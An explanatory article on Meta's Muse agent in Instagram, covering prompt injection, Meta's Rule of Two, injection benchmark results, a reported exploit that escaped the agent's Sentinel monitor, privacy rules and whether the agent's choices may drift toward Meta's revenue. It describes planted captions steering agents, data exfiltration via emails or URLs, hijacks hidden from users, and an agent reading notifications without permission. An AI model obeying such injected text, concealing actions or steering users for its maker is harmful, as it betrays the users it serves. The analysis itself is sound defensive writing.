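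Fewer approval requests also mean that software makes more of the decisions, and software makes mistakes too. Anthropic's automatic approval system for Claude Code catches roughly 83% of what the company calls overeager behaviours before they run. That is plainly worse than an attentive person who understands the command, but it is an open question whether it is better than a tired person clicking "allow".

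It is unclear how far these findings apply to Instagram. A programmer may approve dozens of commands in an afternoon, whereas most people book a hotel only a few times a year, so a request for $450 should get their attention. But they may be answering it on a phone while watching reels. If Muse also asked before looking up each restaurant on an itinerary, the payment request could be the fifteenth request that evening, and by then many people would approve it without reading the dates.

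Experienced Claude Code users supervise partly by interrupting the agent instead of approving each action. They approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt more often while the agent is working. This is harder to do with Muse, because Meta advertises it as an agent that carries on after the user has closed the app, and users can't interrupt if they aren't watching. They could check the list of planned actions from time to time, but they would have to remember to do so, and part of Muse's appeal is that they don't have to.

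## How posts and messages could mislead the agent

An approval request shows the user what Muse is about to do, but usually not why. A request to book a hotel looks the same whether Muse chose the hotel for its price or because a stranger had planted text in a reel to steer Muse.

Planting text like that is called prompt injection. The term covers any content that an AI system is given to read but follows as an instruction. It is possible because a language model receives Meta's rules for the agent, the user's question and the caption of a post as one sequence, and has to work out which parts to obey. Developers train models to make this distinction, but training only makes the right choice more likely. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a set of security guidelines for people who build agents, calls prompt injection "a fundamental, unsolved weakness in all LLMs" (large language models).

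Suppose a user asks Muse to summarise a post about Lisbon, and the caption includes a request for AI agents to search the reader's messages. This injection does no harm if Muse leaves the request out of its summary or tells the user about it, but it has worked if Muse starts searching the messages.

Prompt injection is different from an ordinary false post. If a creator gives the wrong closing time for a museum, Muse still does what the user asked but gets a fact wrong. Checking the museum's website would fix that, but checking facts does little against an injected instruction, which is neither true nor false. A scam aimed at people, such as a fake giveaway, has to persuade the reader, and works just as well on someone who has no agent. When a user asks Muse for something harmful, such as help harassing an ex-partner, the instruction does come from the user, and Muse should refuse it. In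 a prompt injection, the user has done nothing wrong and is often the victim.

Muse can't ignore every instruction it finds, because some useful content, such as a recipe, is made of instructions. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that has to summarise a report of a software problem. The agent discovers that the problem depends on another one and summarises both, which is helpful even though nobody asked for it. They argue that an injection differs from this in where the new instruction came from and how much it changes the task. By that standard, Muse should include "marinate overnight" in a meal plan. But Instagram captions also routinely tell readers to tag three friends or comment to get a link. The creators mean no harm and are addressing people, but an agent that took such a caption literally would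 send messages its user never asked for.

### What Muse reads on Instagram

Much of what people see on Instagram comes from strangers, whose words may appear in captions, pictures or messages. Meta expected Muse to read such material. Sheasha writes that the closed-off environment where Muse works has to process untrusted data, and that Meta had already built a connection to Instagram for the September launch.

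Instagram also makes it easier for an attacker to reach many people at once. An attacker who uses email needs each victim's address, but Instagram may recommend a public post to thousands of users the attacker doesn't know.

The user's own judgement gives some protection, depending on the task. Someone who forwards a single reel to Muse has at least looked at it, but someone who asks Muse to sort four years of saved posts won't reread them first, and creators can edit a caption after people have saved the post. If Muse also summarises missed conversations, as several reports suggest, it reads whatever the sender wrote before the user has seen it. Limiting Muse to messages from friends would help less than it seems, because friends often forward strangers' posts.

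Muse may read posts and messages alongside private data, such as its memory and any connected email or calendar. A malicious caption could still cause a chatbot without access to that data to give a bad answer, but the chatbot would have no emails to leak.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta published the rule on 31 October 2025, about ten months before it launched Muse. It concerns three properties that an agent can have within a single session:

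- It can process untrusted input, such as web pages or emails from strangers.
- It can access private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent should have no more than two of these at once. If a task needs all three in the same session, the agent must not work without a person approving its actions or some other reliable check. A new session starts without the earlier material, so anything an attacker planted there is gone. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections.

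Meta explains the reasoning using the example of an email assistant. An attacker sends a spam message instructing the assistant to collect the contents of the inbox and send them to the attacker. The attack needs all three properties, so removing any one of them stops it. If the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders, the instruction never reaches it. If it has no access to the real inbox, it has no valuable data to send. If it can write only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft, the attacker never receives the data.

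An agent can also change which two properties it has partway through a task. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens the user's files. Meta doesn't list every safe way to do this, but says developers should look for the point where they can break the chain from malicious input to harmful action.

### Three Instagram tasks under the rule

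The rule is older than Muse, and its examples are hypothetical. The assessments below are inferences from the rule and from the design Meta described in September, not Meta's own assessments.

| Task | Untrusted input | Private data | Changes or outside communication | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a meme | The meme and any search results | Not needed, but Muse may have it | Web searches | Checks on outgoing requests once Muse has read personal data |
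| Sorting saved posts | Captions and images | What the user has saved | Posts move between Collections | The user can undo the changes |
| Booking a trip from a stranger's reel | The reel and travel websites | Email, calendar and memory | Muse sends personal details and pays | The user's approval |

To explain a meme, Muse needs only to read untrusted input and perhaps search the web. This is similar to one of the rule's examples, a research assistant that browses freely but has no access to private accounts. Under the rule, however, everything the agent can access counts, even if the task doesn't require it. If Muse can also read the user's email in the same session, it has all three properties, because even a web search can send information out.

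The Sentinel deals with some of this by treating processes more strictly once they have read personal data, much like the switch Meta describes in the rule. Muse can read a stranger's post and search the web, but once it also has private data, it can no longer send things out unchecked. How well this works for memes depends on when Muse loads the user's memories. If it loads them at the start of every conversation, it has read personal data before it sees the meme. Meta would then have to interrupt the user to ask about a web search or give Muse standing permission to search, which would weaken the protection.

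Sorting saved posts has all three properties if the rule is read literally. Strangers write the captions, the choice of what to save is private, and Muse changes the account. The potential harm is small if Muse can only move posts between folders in that session, because an attacker could at worst disorganize the user's Collections. Being able to undo the changes also limits the damage, but it doesn't count as supervision under the rule because it happens afterwards. The danger would be considerably greater if Muse could also send messages in the same session. A list of someone's saved posts may reveal a pregnancy or a plan to leave a job, and the user couldn't take that information back once a stranger had it.

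Booking a trip from a stranger's reel, with email and payment connected, has all three properties, and there is no obvious way to remove one. Muse has to read the reel to find the hotel, may need the calendar to find the dates, and has to send the user's details to the hotel. The rule therefore requires supervision. Meta discusses a similar travel assistant in the rule and proposes two controls. A person confirms every action, including reservations and deposits, and the assistant visits only web addresses from trusted sources, never ones it has built itself. The second control matters because an agent could leak private data by including it in an address it visits.

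Muse's approval requests for purchases correspond to the first control. Its other safeguards each limit one property. Keeping passwords out of the cell and filtering one-time passcodes out of email reduce the private data Muse can access. The single-use card number limits what it can do with money, and the Sentinel limits where it can send things. None of them removes the untrusted input, because Muse has to read the reel to plan the trip the user wants. A user who grants a broad advance permission, such as "book my travel", gives up much of the supervision the rule requires.

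### How often such attacks succeed

Muse launched on version 1.3 of Muse Spark. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026) describes a model that confirms with the user before consequential actions, and Meta held back the model's most intensive reasoning mode for more safety testing. Both are reassuring, but neither is a measurement of how well the model resists injections. Detailed figures are available for version 1.1, from July.

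Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) tested the model alone, without the safeguards that Meta later built around Muse. In AgentDojo, a public test that includes unauthorised bank transfers and data theft, a program attacked the model during ordinary tasks and revised each attack that failed. The security company Gray Swan ran a second test with its own private collection of strong attacks. The third, SWE-PI Agent, is Meta's own test for coding agents, in which the attacker hides instructions in a project's documentation and tries to steal a secret key. The figures below are the share of cases in which at least one attack succeeded.

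| Test | Attempts | Muse Spark 1.0 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 1 | 11.9% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo | 5 | 33.8% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Gray Swan | 1 | 6.1% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Gray Swan | 10 | 31.8% | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| Gray Swan | 100 | 66.6% | 23.8% | 9.6% |
| SWE-PI Agent | 1 | not given | 24.2% | 1.5% |
| SWE-PI Agent | 5 | not given | 68.2% | 8.3% |

Muse Spark became much more resistant to injections in a few months. In April, Meta acknowledged in its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* that the first version was susceptible to them when working as an agent. By July, single attempts against its successor rarely worked in the first two tests.

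A low success rate per attempt protects users much less when attackers can keep trying, and posting on Instagram takes little effort. If each attack in Gray Swan's test had a 0.3% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of a hundred would work would be 1 − 0.997^100, or about 26%, which is close to the measured figure of 23.8%.

If 10,000 people each asked Muse about the same malicious post, at a rate of 0.3% about 30 of their agents would follow its instructions. The actual number could be close to zero or in the thousands, because a post that fools one person's Muse will probably fool many others. An attacker can also test a post on their own account before publishing it. Muse has defences that the tested model lacked, so 0.3% is only an illustration.

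The coding test is the most worrying of the three. No attack on Muse Spark 1.1 succeeded in a simpler version with small handcrafted tasks, but nearly a quarter succeeded at the first attempt in realistic projects. This is probably because coding agents have good reason to follow a project's documentation, so a malicious line there looks like part of the job. A recipe or travel guide has a similar role when someone asks Muse to turn it into a plan. This is only an analogy, though, and a recipe reel gives Muse far less reason to hand over a password than a software project might give a coding agent to use a key. Meta notes that the risk is substantially lower for general uses without access to files or tools, but Muse has access to both.

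A public competition earlier this year suggests that the weakness is common to the whole industry. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and that no model withstood all of them. Gray Swan, which ran the competition, published the results in March, before Meta released Muse Spark. The paper on the results, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), has co-authors from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, and British and American government institutes. The attackers had to hijack the agent and hide the hijacking from the user. A Muse user who receives a normal summary of a reel has no reason to check what else the agent did.

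Meta also offers to pay outsiders who find prompt injections. On launch day, it opened Muse's bug bounty, a programme that rewards people for reporting security flaws, to anyone. According to Sheasha, rewards go up to $300,000, and up to $130,000 for a successful prompt injection that affects one user. The offer shows that Meta considers such attacks possible and wants to hear about them before criminals use them. Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026) reported in September that an outside researcher had used the programme to report a serious flaw, a way into a user's virtual machine.

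### Limits outside the model

Christodorescu and colleagues argue that developers should treat the model as a component they can't trust. Even if a filter correctly refuses 99% of unauthorised requests, an attacker can search for the 1% it lets through. Firm limits should be enforced by ordinary software, which can apply a rule every time, because nobody can prove that a language model will always follow one.

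Much of Muse's design follows this argument. Even if a reel completely fooled the model, Muse couldn't reveal a password it never had. Sheasha also describes separate models and classifiers, outside the cell, that check the main model's inputs and outputs for signs of injection. An attacker has to get past those as well, but they can fail in the same way as the filter in the 99% example.

Limits outside the model also depend on software that may contain mistakes. On 20 November, four days before Muse reached Instagram, the security firm NebuSec published an attack that began when Muse opened a malicious web page. According to The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026), the page could alter a user's conversations and stored memories and copy them to an outside server, without any approval request. The researchers then combined a flaw in Muse's built-in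 browser with one in Linux, the operating system underneath, and took full control of the user's virtual machine. That gave them access to the stored credentials and the Sentinel, but they didn't get into other users' machines.

This laboratory demonstration showed that someone can get around the Sentinel by exploiting software flaws, without misleading the model. It doesn't show that Muse follows instructions in captions. NebuSec says Muse's team fixed every flaw before publication, but Meta had not publicly confirmed this when The Hacker News reported it on 21 November. The risk matters for the Instagram feature because planning a trip from a reel can involve opening dozens of web pages.

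Even flawless software would have trouble recognising a permitted action done for the wrong reason. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that the right permissions depend on the task, which users describe in a sentence or two of ordinary language. The Sentinel can detect that Muse is sending a name and dates to a hotel's website, but it would have much more difficulty determining whether the user would have wanted that hotel. In one approach they describe, the agent writes its plan as a short program, which other software can check against the user's goal before anything runs. This works better for clearly defined tasks, such as booking a named hotel, than for a request for a nice weekend based on saved reels.

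In such cases the user has to decide, and may miss the problem too. Meta warns in its rule that people may confirm a request blindly, and Christodorescu and colleagues list human weakness as a factor in an attack on Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent.

Bad advice gets past nearly all of these limits. If hidden text in a reel leads Muse to recommend a particular hotel and leave out the complaints about it, Muse doesn't ask the user for approval, because it hasn't sent anything to a stranger or spent any money. The user trusts the recommendation and books the room themselves. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's answers, and classes it as a less serious consequence of injection. That is reasonable when the misinformation leads to a disappointing restaurant, but less so when it is a claim that a dish is safe for someone with a peanut allergy.

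Bad advice could also outlast the conversation. If Muse stored "prefers this hotel chain" in its memory, it might use that for the next trip, after the user had forgotten the reel. Christodorescu and colleagues' eleven case studies include an attack on ChatGPT's long-term memory, so the concern isn't specific to Muse. Users can ask Muse to forget something, but they have to notice it first. For a purchase that matters, they are better off checking Muse's recommendation against a source the reel's creator doesn't control, such as guest reviews on a booking site they open themselves.

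## Who can see and use the data

The same memory that could let a stranger's suggestion influence next year's trip also stores facts about the user and the user's friends. Meta advertises Muse as private, which could mean that Meta's staff can't read the data, that they can but aren't allowed to, that Meta won't use it for advertising or AI training, or that Meta deletes it after a while. A product can be private in one of these senses but not in another. For example, a company could delete every message after a day but use it to choose ads in the meantime.

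Who can see and use the data also depends on where it is stored. Instagram stores records of what people do in the app, such as saving and liking posts. The Secure VM stores Muse's memories and data from connected services. SiliconANGLE notes that these services can include financial, health and smart-home apps, so Meta is asking for access to far more data than it can get from Facebook and Instagram. Instagram and the Secure VM probably both store the messages people type to Muse in Instagram.

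| | Instagram activity | Messages to Muse in Instagram | Data in the Secure VM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can technically read it | Meta | Meta | Meta, unless it releases Confidential VM |
| Who may read it | Meta, under Instagram's privacy policy | Unclear for Instagram's copy | The user and Muse; Meta's policies bar its staff |
| What Meta may use it for | Personalisation, ads and AI development | Training, unless the user opts out; probably not ads | Not ads; unclear for training |
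| How long Meta keeps it | Saved posts stay until the user removes them | No period given at launch | No period given at launch |

### What Meta can read, and what it has promised

The Secure VM keeps a user's data from other people's agents, but not from Meta. David Singleton, a vice-president of engineering at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told Wired that company policy doesn't allow Meta to look inside users' VMs, though it technically could, according to SiliconANGLE.

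The policy should stop a merely curious employee from looking at the data. It does less against someone who steals an employee's access, and it wouldn't stop Meta from handing over data under a court order, because Meta can read the data it holds. Meta can also change the policy.

In September, Meta said that Muse doesn't share a person's conversations or the data in their virtual machine with Meta's ad systems. It also said people can opt out of having their interactions train its AI models, which implies that Meta may train on those interactions unless the user opts out. KBY Technologies' *Meta Muse AI Agent UK Launch*, a consumer guide from November, adds that users can turn training off in the settings at any time.

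It is unclear what counts as an interaction. Suppose a user asks when their next appointment is, and Muse finds the answer in an email from a hospital. The email stays in the VM, but Muse's answer repeats part of it. If Meta trains on both sides of the conversation, a medical detail could enter the training data. Anyone who plans to connect an email account should probably switch training off first.

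Meta's launch announcement doesn't give a deadline for deleting Muse conversations. Users can disconnect a service or tell Muse to "forget" something it has learned, but neither necessarily deletes every copy of the data. If a user with training switched on tells Muse that their sister is pregnant, then later asks it to forget this, Muse should stop using the fact. But the original message may still be in the chat history, and if Meta has already trained a model on the conversation, the command almost certainly won't change that model.

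There is still no reliable way to remove one person's details from a trained model, as the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has accepted. In October, the ICO announced that ten AI developers, including Meta, had changed how they handle personal data or had promised to. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, reported that the developers would explain more clearly how they train on personal information and make it easier for people to exercise their rights. A model trained on billions of messages is unlikely to reproduce a single remark about someone's sister. The risk is greater for details that appear many times, or for an unusual string such as a full name with an address.

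### The encrypted version

Meta plans to make the data unreadable to its own staff with Muse Confidential VM, which it promised in September to release later in the year. The product would encrypt the whole VM, including conversations, with a key that only the user holds. SiliconANGLE reports that each VM would run in a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that shields a program's data even from the computer's operator. Encrypting stored data wouldn't be enough, because Muse has to decrypt an email to read it, and an ordinary server's operator could copy the text at that moment.

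Meta had probably not released Confidential VM by the time Muse reached Instagram. When KBY Technologies listed Muse's protections on 24 November, it described a separate virtual computer for each user but did not mention a version that Meta cannot access. Meta's schedule gives it until the end of December to release one.

Even after a release, encrypting the VM might not fully protect a chat that began in Instagram. Meta's description covers everything in the VM, but a message typed in the Instagram inbox passes through Instagram first, and the thread remains visible in the app. Instagram therefore very likely stores its own copy, which the VM's encryption wouldn't cover. Meta could encrypt the Instagram thread as well, but its announcement doesn't mention doing so.

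Meta may also be able to see the user's words when the language model processes them. A model as capable as Muse Spark probably runs on shared servers rather than inside each user's VM. If so, Muse has to send the user's words out of the VM to get a reply, and Confidential VM would keep them from Meta only if the model's servers had similar protection.

### Whose rules cover a Muse chat in Instagram

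Meta made its advertising promise in September, before people could message Muse in Instagram. Instagram's privacy policy is much more permissive. Naidu reports that it covers people's interactions with "AI at Meta", including the content of their messages. Meta can use these interactions to provide services to businesses and to personalise ads on its Audience Network, which places ads in other companies' apps. It can also share information with others, including law enforcement.

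Meta has promised not to use what people ask Muse for advertising, but Instagram's policy permits this if Muse counts as "AI at Meta". In that case, someone who asked Muse for hotels in Lisbon could start seeing ads for flights there.

Muse's and Instagram's rules probably both apply to the chat. Muse's likely apply because the chat requires a linked Muse account and also appears in the Muse app. Instagram's likely apply because the user types the message into Instagram, which has to process it. It is harder to tell which rule applies when the two conflict.

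There is a good case that the promise takes precedence over Instagram's policy. Meta made the promise specifically about Muse, while the policy is general and older than the agent. Meta also repeated the promise at the UK launch, on the same day it announced the Instagram feature. If it then used Muse conversations for advertising because people had typed them in Instagram, it could be accused of deceiving its customers.

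Meta promised that Muse doesn't share conversations with the ad systems, but that wording may not cover messages sent to Muse in Instagram. The promise is enough in the Muse app, where the conversation starts with Muse. In Instagram, the message reaches Instagram first, so Meta could use it for ads without Muse sharing anything. Meta repeated the promise in the UK, but that doesn't settle the matter because the UK launch didn't include the Instagram thread. KBY Technologies also reports Meta's assurance that it keeps people's information and logins on Muse's virtual computer and not in its other services, which can't be literally true of a conversation that people read in their Instagram inbox.

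Meta probably doesn't use the text of these chats to choose ads, but it could rule this out more clearly by stating in Instagram's policy that Muse conversations are excluded from advertising.

Even if the promise holds, Meta could learn a lot from what people do around the chat. Suppose a pregnant user forwards a post about prams to Muse. Instagram can record that they shared the post, as it could if they had sent it to a friend. Muse then sorts their saved posts and creates a Collection called "Baby", which is part of their Instagram account. Later, they buy a pram that Muse found, and the shop may report the sale to Meta, which collects information from partners and vendors, as Naidu notes. Without reading the conversation, the ad systems could infer from any of these that the user is expecting a child.

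Naidu reports that Instagram's revised policy lets Meta develop its AI using posts, comments, audio and AI chats. Switching off training in Muse's settings therefore might not stop Meta from training on Instagram's copy of the thread or the posts a user forwarded, though the user may assume the setting covers everything they do with the agent.

### What the end of encrypted DMs changed

Messages from friends raise a further problem because the user didn't write them. Muse can probably read other threads to recap missed conversations. According to KBY Technologies, Meta lists Instagram among the services people can connect to Muse, but it is unclear whether they can let Muse see their saved posts without also letting it see their DMs.

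Until May, Muse would have had trouble reading some of these threads. Dayanand (2026) explained in *Instagram DMs are changing today. Here is what users need to know* that Instagram had offered optional end-to-end encryption since December 2023. This encryption lets only the sender and the recipient read a message, so an agent in Meta's cloud couldn't have summarised such a thread unless the user's phone had sent it the readable text. Meta withdrew the option on 8 May 2026 and returned to standard encryption, which protects messages as they cross the internet but leaves Meta technically able to read the text and open the pictures, videos and voice notes.

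The end of optional end-to-end encryption in Instagram DMs matters less than some coverage implied, because Instagram could already read the messages of anyone who had never turned it on. Gioino (2026), for example, wrote in *Your Instagram DMs are no longer encrypted* that Instagram would be able to read people's DMs again. The change also doesn't affect Meta's access to messages that people send to Muse. End-to-end encryption would have protected those messages from outsiders, but Meta could still have read them on arrival because it runs the computer that receives them.

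Meta said it withdrew encryption from DMs because very few people had chosen to use it. Sifaoui (2026) replied in *Built to fail* that low use was predictable, because Meta had left the option off by default and offered it only in some regions. This is a good reason not to treat low use as low demand, but it doesn't show that Meta had a hidden motive. Withdrawing encryption also had a benefit, since access to messages makes it easier for Meta to spot harmful content, as the British consumer organisation Which? points out.

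Some of the suspicion comes from the timing. Truță (2026) noted in *Instagram Drops Encrypted DMs* that encryption ended less than a year after Meta disclosed plans to personalise ads using conversations with its AI assistant. Those plans did not cover messages between friends, however. There is also no good evidence that Meta ended encryption to prepare for Muse, although ending it removed an obstacle to an agent that recaps DMs. Without encryption, Meta can read the messages, but whether Muse reads them depends on its access to the inbox, and whether they influence ads depends on Meta's policies.

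### People who never agreed

In Meta's dinner-party example, the guests told the host about their diets and presumably didn't expect the host to tell Meta's agent. A diet can also suggest a person's religion ("no pork") or an illness ("no gluten").

Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, warned that Meta's 3.9 billion users could feed Muse's memory of friends, family and contacts, and that there is no way to opt out. That figure is Meta's whole audience, so it is a poor estimate of how many people Muse has information about now. Faisal (2026), in *UK Regulators Put Meta's Muse on Notice on Launch Day*, put Muse's downloads at more than 10 million by late November. If every download had produced one active user, and Muse stored information about 30 people for each user, there would be 300 million entries, with many people appearing several times.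 That is far below 3.9 billion, but it would still include many people who never signed up.

Suppose three of Ana's friends have each told Muse that she has coeliac disease. Each friend's VM stores the fact separately, so Muse doesn't automatically build a single file on Ana. But she can't control any of the entries, because the "forget" command and the training setting belong to her friends. To have the diagnosis removed, she would have to find out which of them use Muse and ask each one. Meta can train on the diagnosis if even one of those friends has left training on.

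Muse may also collect information about people in ways its user didn't expect. ClawBeat's *Meta’s New Muse AI Agent May Be the Creepiest Ever Released* (2026) relays an Inc. magazine report that Muse picked up private texts from Apple's Messages app by monitoring notifications, seemingly without explicit permission. Singleton later tried to clarify how the notification scanning worked. This account is third-hand and shows little about how often this happens. If it is broadly right, though, a friend's Instagram message could reach Muse through a notification even if Muse had no access to the thread.

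Some users choose to connect their messages. KBY Technologies reports that the BBC's technology editor, who tried Muse for a week before the UK launch, winced at connecting phone messages and a personal email account and calendar, but kept Muse away from work accounts. Keeping it out of work accounts matters most for people with a duty to protect others. *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users*, published by the Freedom of the Press Foundation, which teaches journalists digital security, warns that agents may behave unexpectedly after people give them access to a lot of personal data. If a journalist let Muse recap their DMs, it might read messages from a confidential source.

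People who post have a weaker claim to secrecy, since they chose to publish. But people who let strangers see a picture haven't necessarily agreed to everything a stranger might do with it, as Meta found in July 2026. Its picture generator, Muse Image, let people use pictures from other people's public Instagram accounts. The entertainment site Pajiba described users sharing instructions for turning this off in the settings, which means it was on by default. Meta dropped the feature after many complaints.

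That episode suggests that Meta will give up a default when enough people object to it. The agent's use of posts is less likely to provoke such a reaction. People may come across generated pictures of themselves, but creators won't see the shopping list that Muse made from their recipe reel. The use is also much milder, because a shopping list contains facts that any viewer could have copied, whereas a picture generator can put a person in a scene that never took place.

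It is unclear whether Muse can open forwarded posts from private accounts. If someone forwards a friend's holiday photo, the friend has approved that person as a follower but has never approved Meta's agent.

### The UK launch and the data regulator

Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November, the day it announced the Instagram feature. The ICO and the competition and financial regulators responded the same day. *Meta expands Muse to the U.K* (Hutchinson, 2026) notes continuing concerns about what user data the agent may be accessing.

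Paul Arnold, the ICO's chief executive, said in the *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) that the regulator had been clear with Meta before the launch about its duties under data protection law. These include ensuring that "users and the wider public" can meaningfully understand and control how Muse uses their personal data. The wider public includes people like Ana, who have no Muse account. All the controls Meta described in its launch announcement are for users, so it is hard to see how Meta meets this requirement for everyone else.

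Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. Arnold said it would let the ICO examine the technology, the user experience and people's feedback as Muse develops. Continuing scrutiny suits a product that changes every few weeks, since a single inspection would soon be out of date. But the statement doesn't specify how often Meta must report, or whether the ICO will publish what it learns. Meta could presumably withdraw from the scheme, though it would still have to comply with the law. The statement isn't an approval of Muse, and KBY Technologies points out that the ICO hasn't accused Muse of breaking any rule either.

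The ICO also published its expectations for consumer agents in general. According to KBY Technologies, the ICO wants companies to build in privacy "by design and default", and says it will act if they rush to market without giving users meaningful controls. Muse's separate virtual machines are a serious attempt at privacy by design, but its default is less impressive because users have to switch training off themselves.

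Companies can't escape these duties by blaming the agent. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reported that Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said in October that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO had by then contacted several developers after reports of agents getting round safeguards. Heaton, who advises businesses on technology, argues that a business using an agent is responsible for the personal data it handles, and that the agent's developer mostly is not. On that view, a café owner who let Muse go through customers' DMs would be responsible for the personal data in them.

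The regulator's *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), published eleven days before the launch, covers ads in chatbots and agents that shop on people's behalf. It also discusses how the law applies to inferences about people and to special category data, the legal term for sensitive information such as health and religious belief. An agent that inferred from a shopping list that someone had coeliac disease would raise both issues.

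The ICO and the competition regulator advise users to start with an agent's most limited mode, check whether each permission covers one task or continues afterwards, and find out how to edit or delete what is in its memory. The ICO also asks people to think carefully before giving an agent access to information about friends, family and colleagues. The ICO's formal guidance is due in spring 2027.

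None of the UK announcements included the Muse thread in Instagram. UK users got Muse through its own app, the web and WhatsApp. They can still connect their Instagram accounts, so Muse may be able to use some of their Instagram data without appearing in their inbox. The ICO's scheme covers Muse as a product, which should allow the regulator to examine that connection before Meta decides whether to bring the thread to the UK.

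## Whether the agent serves the user or Meta

A user could keep all of this data private and still get poor advice if Muse favoured the hotels and shops that made money for Meta. An agent is loyal if it pursues its user's goals even when its maker would gain from a different result. "Loyal" here describes only the agent's behaviour.

An agent can be inaccurate without being disloyal. If it sometimes misreads hotel prices, then over many bookings its mistakes should hurt Meta about as often as they help it, whereas a disloyal agent's choices lean towards its maker. In its research paper *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition and consumer regulator, lists the risk that an agent is not a "faithful servant" separately from the risk of errors.

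An agent can follow a user's instructions and still be disloyal, because instructions always leave some choices to the agent. If forty hotels fit a request for "three nights in Lisbon for under $500", the agent could pick the one that pays Meta. An agent could also keep everything it knows about a user private and still be disloyal by using that information to work out which expensive hotel they would accept.

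### Two hotels, one commission

Suppose a user asks Muse to find and book those three nights, and Muse narrows the search to two hotels on the same street with the same guest rating. Hotel A costs $150 a night and hotel B costs $165. Hotel B pays Meta 10% of any booking made through Muse, while hotel A pays nothing. Both hotels and the commission are invented.

A loyal agent would book hotel A for $450. If Muse books hotel B instead, the user pays $495, which is still under the limit, and Meta earns $49.50. None of Muse's safeguards would stop this. The Sentinel would let the payment through because the user's permissions allow it. The approval request would accurately show $495 going to hotel B but wouldn't mention hotel A, so the user would have little reason to refuse.

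One such booking would prove very little. Hotel B might include breakfast, or the user might once have told Muse that they hate stairs. Evidence that an agent isn't serving the user would have to show that, over many bookings, it favours the paying hotel more often than reasons like these can explain.

Now suppose that hotel B pays no commission but advertises heavily on Instagram. Meta earns nothing extra from a booking there, but the hotel will probably keep buying advertisements if bookings keep coming. The result could favour hotel B even if Muse were neutral, because people can only save what Instagram has shown them, and they are more likely to have seen a hotel that paid to appear. If Muse plans a trip from saved posts, it may compare five hotels fairly but leave out hotel A because the user never saved it. A loyal agent would also search beyond the user's saved posts, at least for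 an expensive purchase.

### The argument that Muse will drift towards Meta's interests

The worry about Muse doesn't require anyone at Meta to order it to cheat its users. It needs only these claims:

1. Meta earns more when people spend time in its apps and when businesses reach customers through them.
2. Muse influences what people buy.
3. Users can't easily see why Muse chose one option over another.
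4. When a company profits from choices its customers can't check, those choices tend to drift in the company's favour.
5. Muse's choices will therefore drift in Meta's favour.

The first claim is clearly true of Meta as a whole, which makes most of its money from advertising. It is less clearly true of Muse, which carries no ads. But Muse already has at least one direct conflict of interest. Social Media Today reported in September that businesses can connect the agent to their Meta ads accounts and get guidance on marketing across the company's apps. If a café owner asks Muse whether to spend $1,000 on Instagram ads or on a sign outside the shop, Meta gains only if the answer is Instagram ads. This example is a better test of whom Muse serves than the two hotels, which depend on a hypothetical commission.

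Muse's influence on purchases should grow as people delegate more. Someone who asks for a price comparison still chooses the shoes, but someone who asks Muse to buy a pair for under $100 leaves most of the choice to Muse. In *Agentic AI and consumers*, the CMA warns that people who delegate for a long time may become less able to notice when an agent's choices don't match their preferences.

Muse's record of its actions can show that it opened both hotels' websites, but not necessarily why it preferred one. Asking Muse doesn't settle the matter, because a language model can write a plausible case for either hotel. Personalisation also makes steering harder to notice. If everyone who asked for a Lisbon hotel got the same answer, people could compare their results, but two users who get different hotels will assume that Muse took their different tastes into account.

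The claim about drift is the most uncertain of the four. Drift could happen through ordinary product testing, without anyone deciding to mislead users. For example, Meta's engineers might test two versions of Muse and keep the one whose users complete more purchases. If one version confidently recommends a single hotel and the other describes three hotels and their drawbacks, the confident version may well win. The CMA has a similar concern about agents that companies optimise for engagement or for "conversion", the marketing term for turning a visitor into a buyer.

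Meta also has strong reasons to prevent this. An agent is worth much more to Meta if people trust it with their email and their money, and Meta could lose that trust in a scandal over a $49.50 commission. Users can also ask another company's assistant about the same hotel. But these pressures only work if users or journalists can detect the steering, which depends heavily on how visible Muse's choices are.

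### Meta's reply, and the revenue it is exploring

Meta argues that Muse serves the user because Meta sells no advertising in the agent, offers subscriptions, and lets users control what the agent does. The lack of advertising removes the most obvious conflict of interest, since a hotel can't pay to appear first in Muse's answer the way it can in many search engines.

Subscriptions also give Meta a reason to serve the user, because paying customers can leave if the advice is bad. But Meta expects most people to stay on the free tier. Alexandr Wang told Axios that the paid tiers, at $20 and $100 a month, are for heavy users and help cover computing costs. The free tier has a generous limit of 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a week, according to Social Media Today.

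Rough arithmetic shows why Meta might want income besides subscriptions. *Meta to launch Muse AI assistant in UK within weeks* (Ingham, 2026) reports that Muse had more than 11 million users in the US and Canada by early November. If 5% of them paid $20 a month, Meta would collect $11 million a month, or $1 per user. The commission on the Lisbon booking would then be worth as much as four years of the average user's subscription revenue. The 5% is a guess, but even if 20% paid, the commission would be worth slightly more than a year of that revenue.

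Wang also told Axios that Meta was exploring commerce opportunities that could bring in additional revenue. Axios gives no details, and the remark doesn't commit Meta to anything. The details matter because different ways of charging would give Meta different reasons to prefer one hotel over another.

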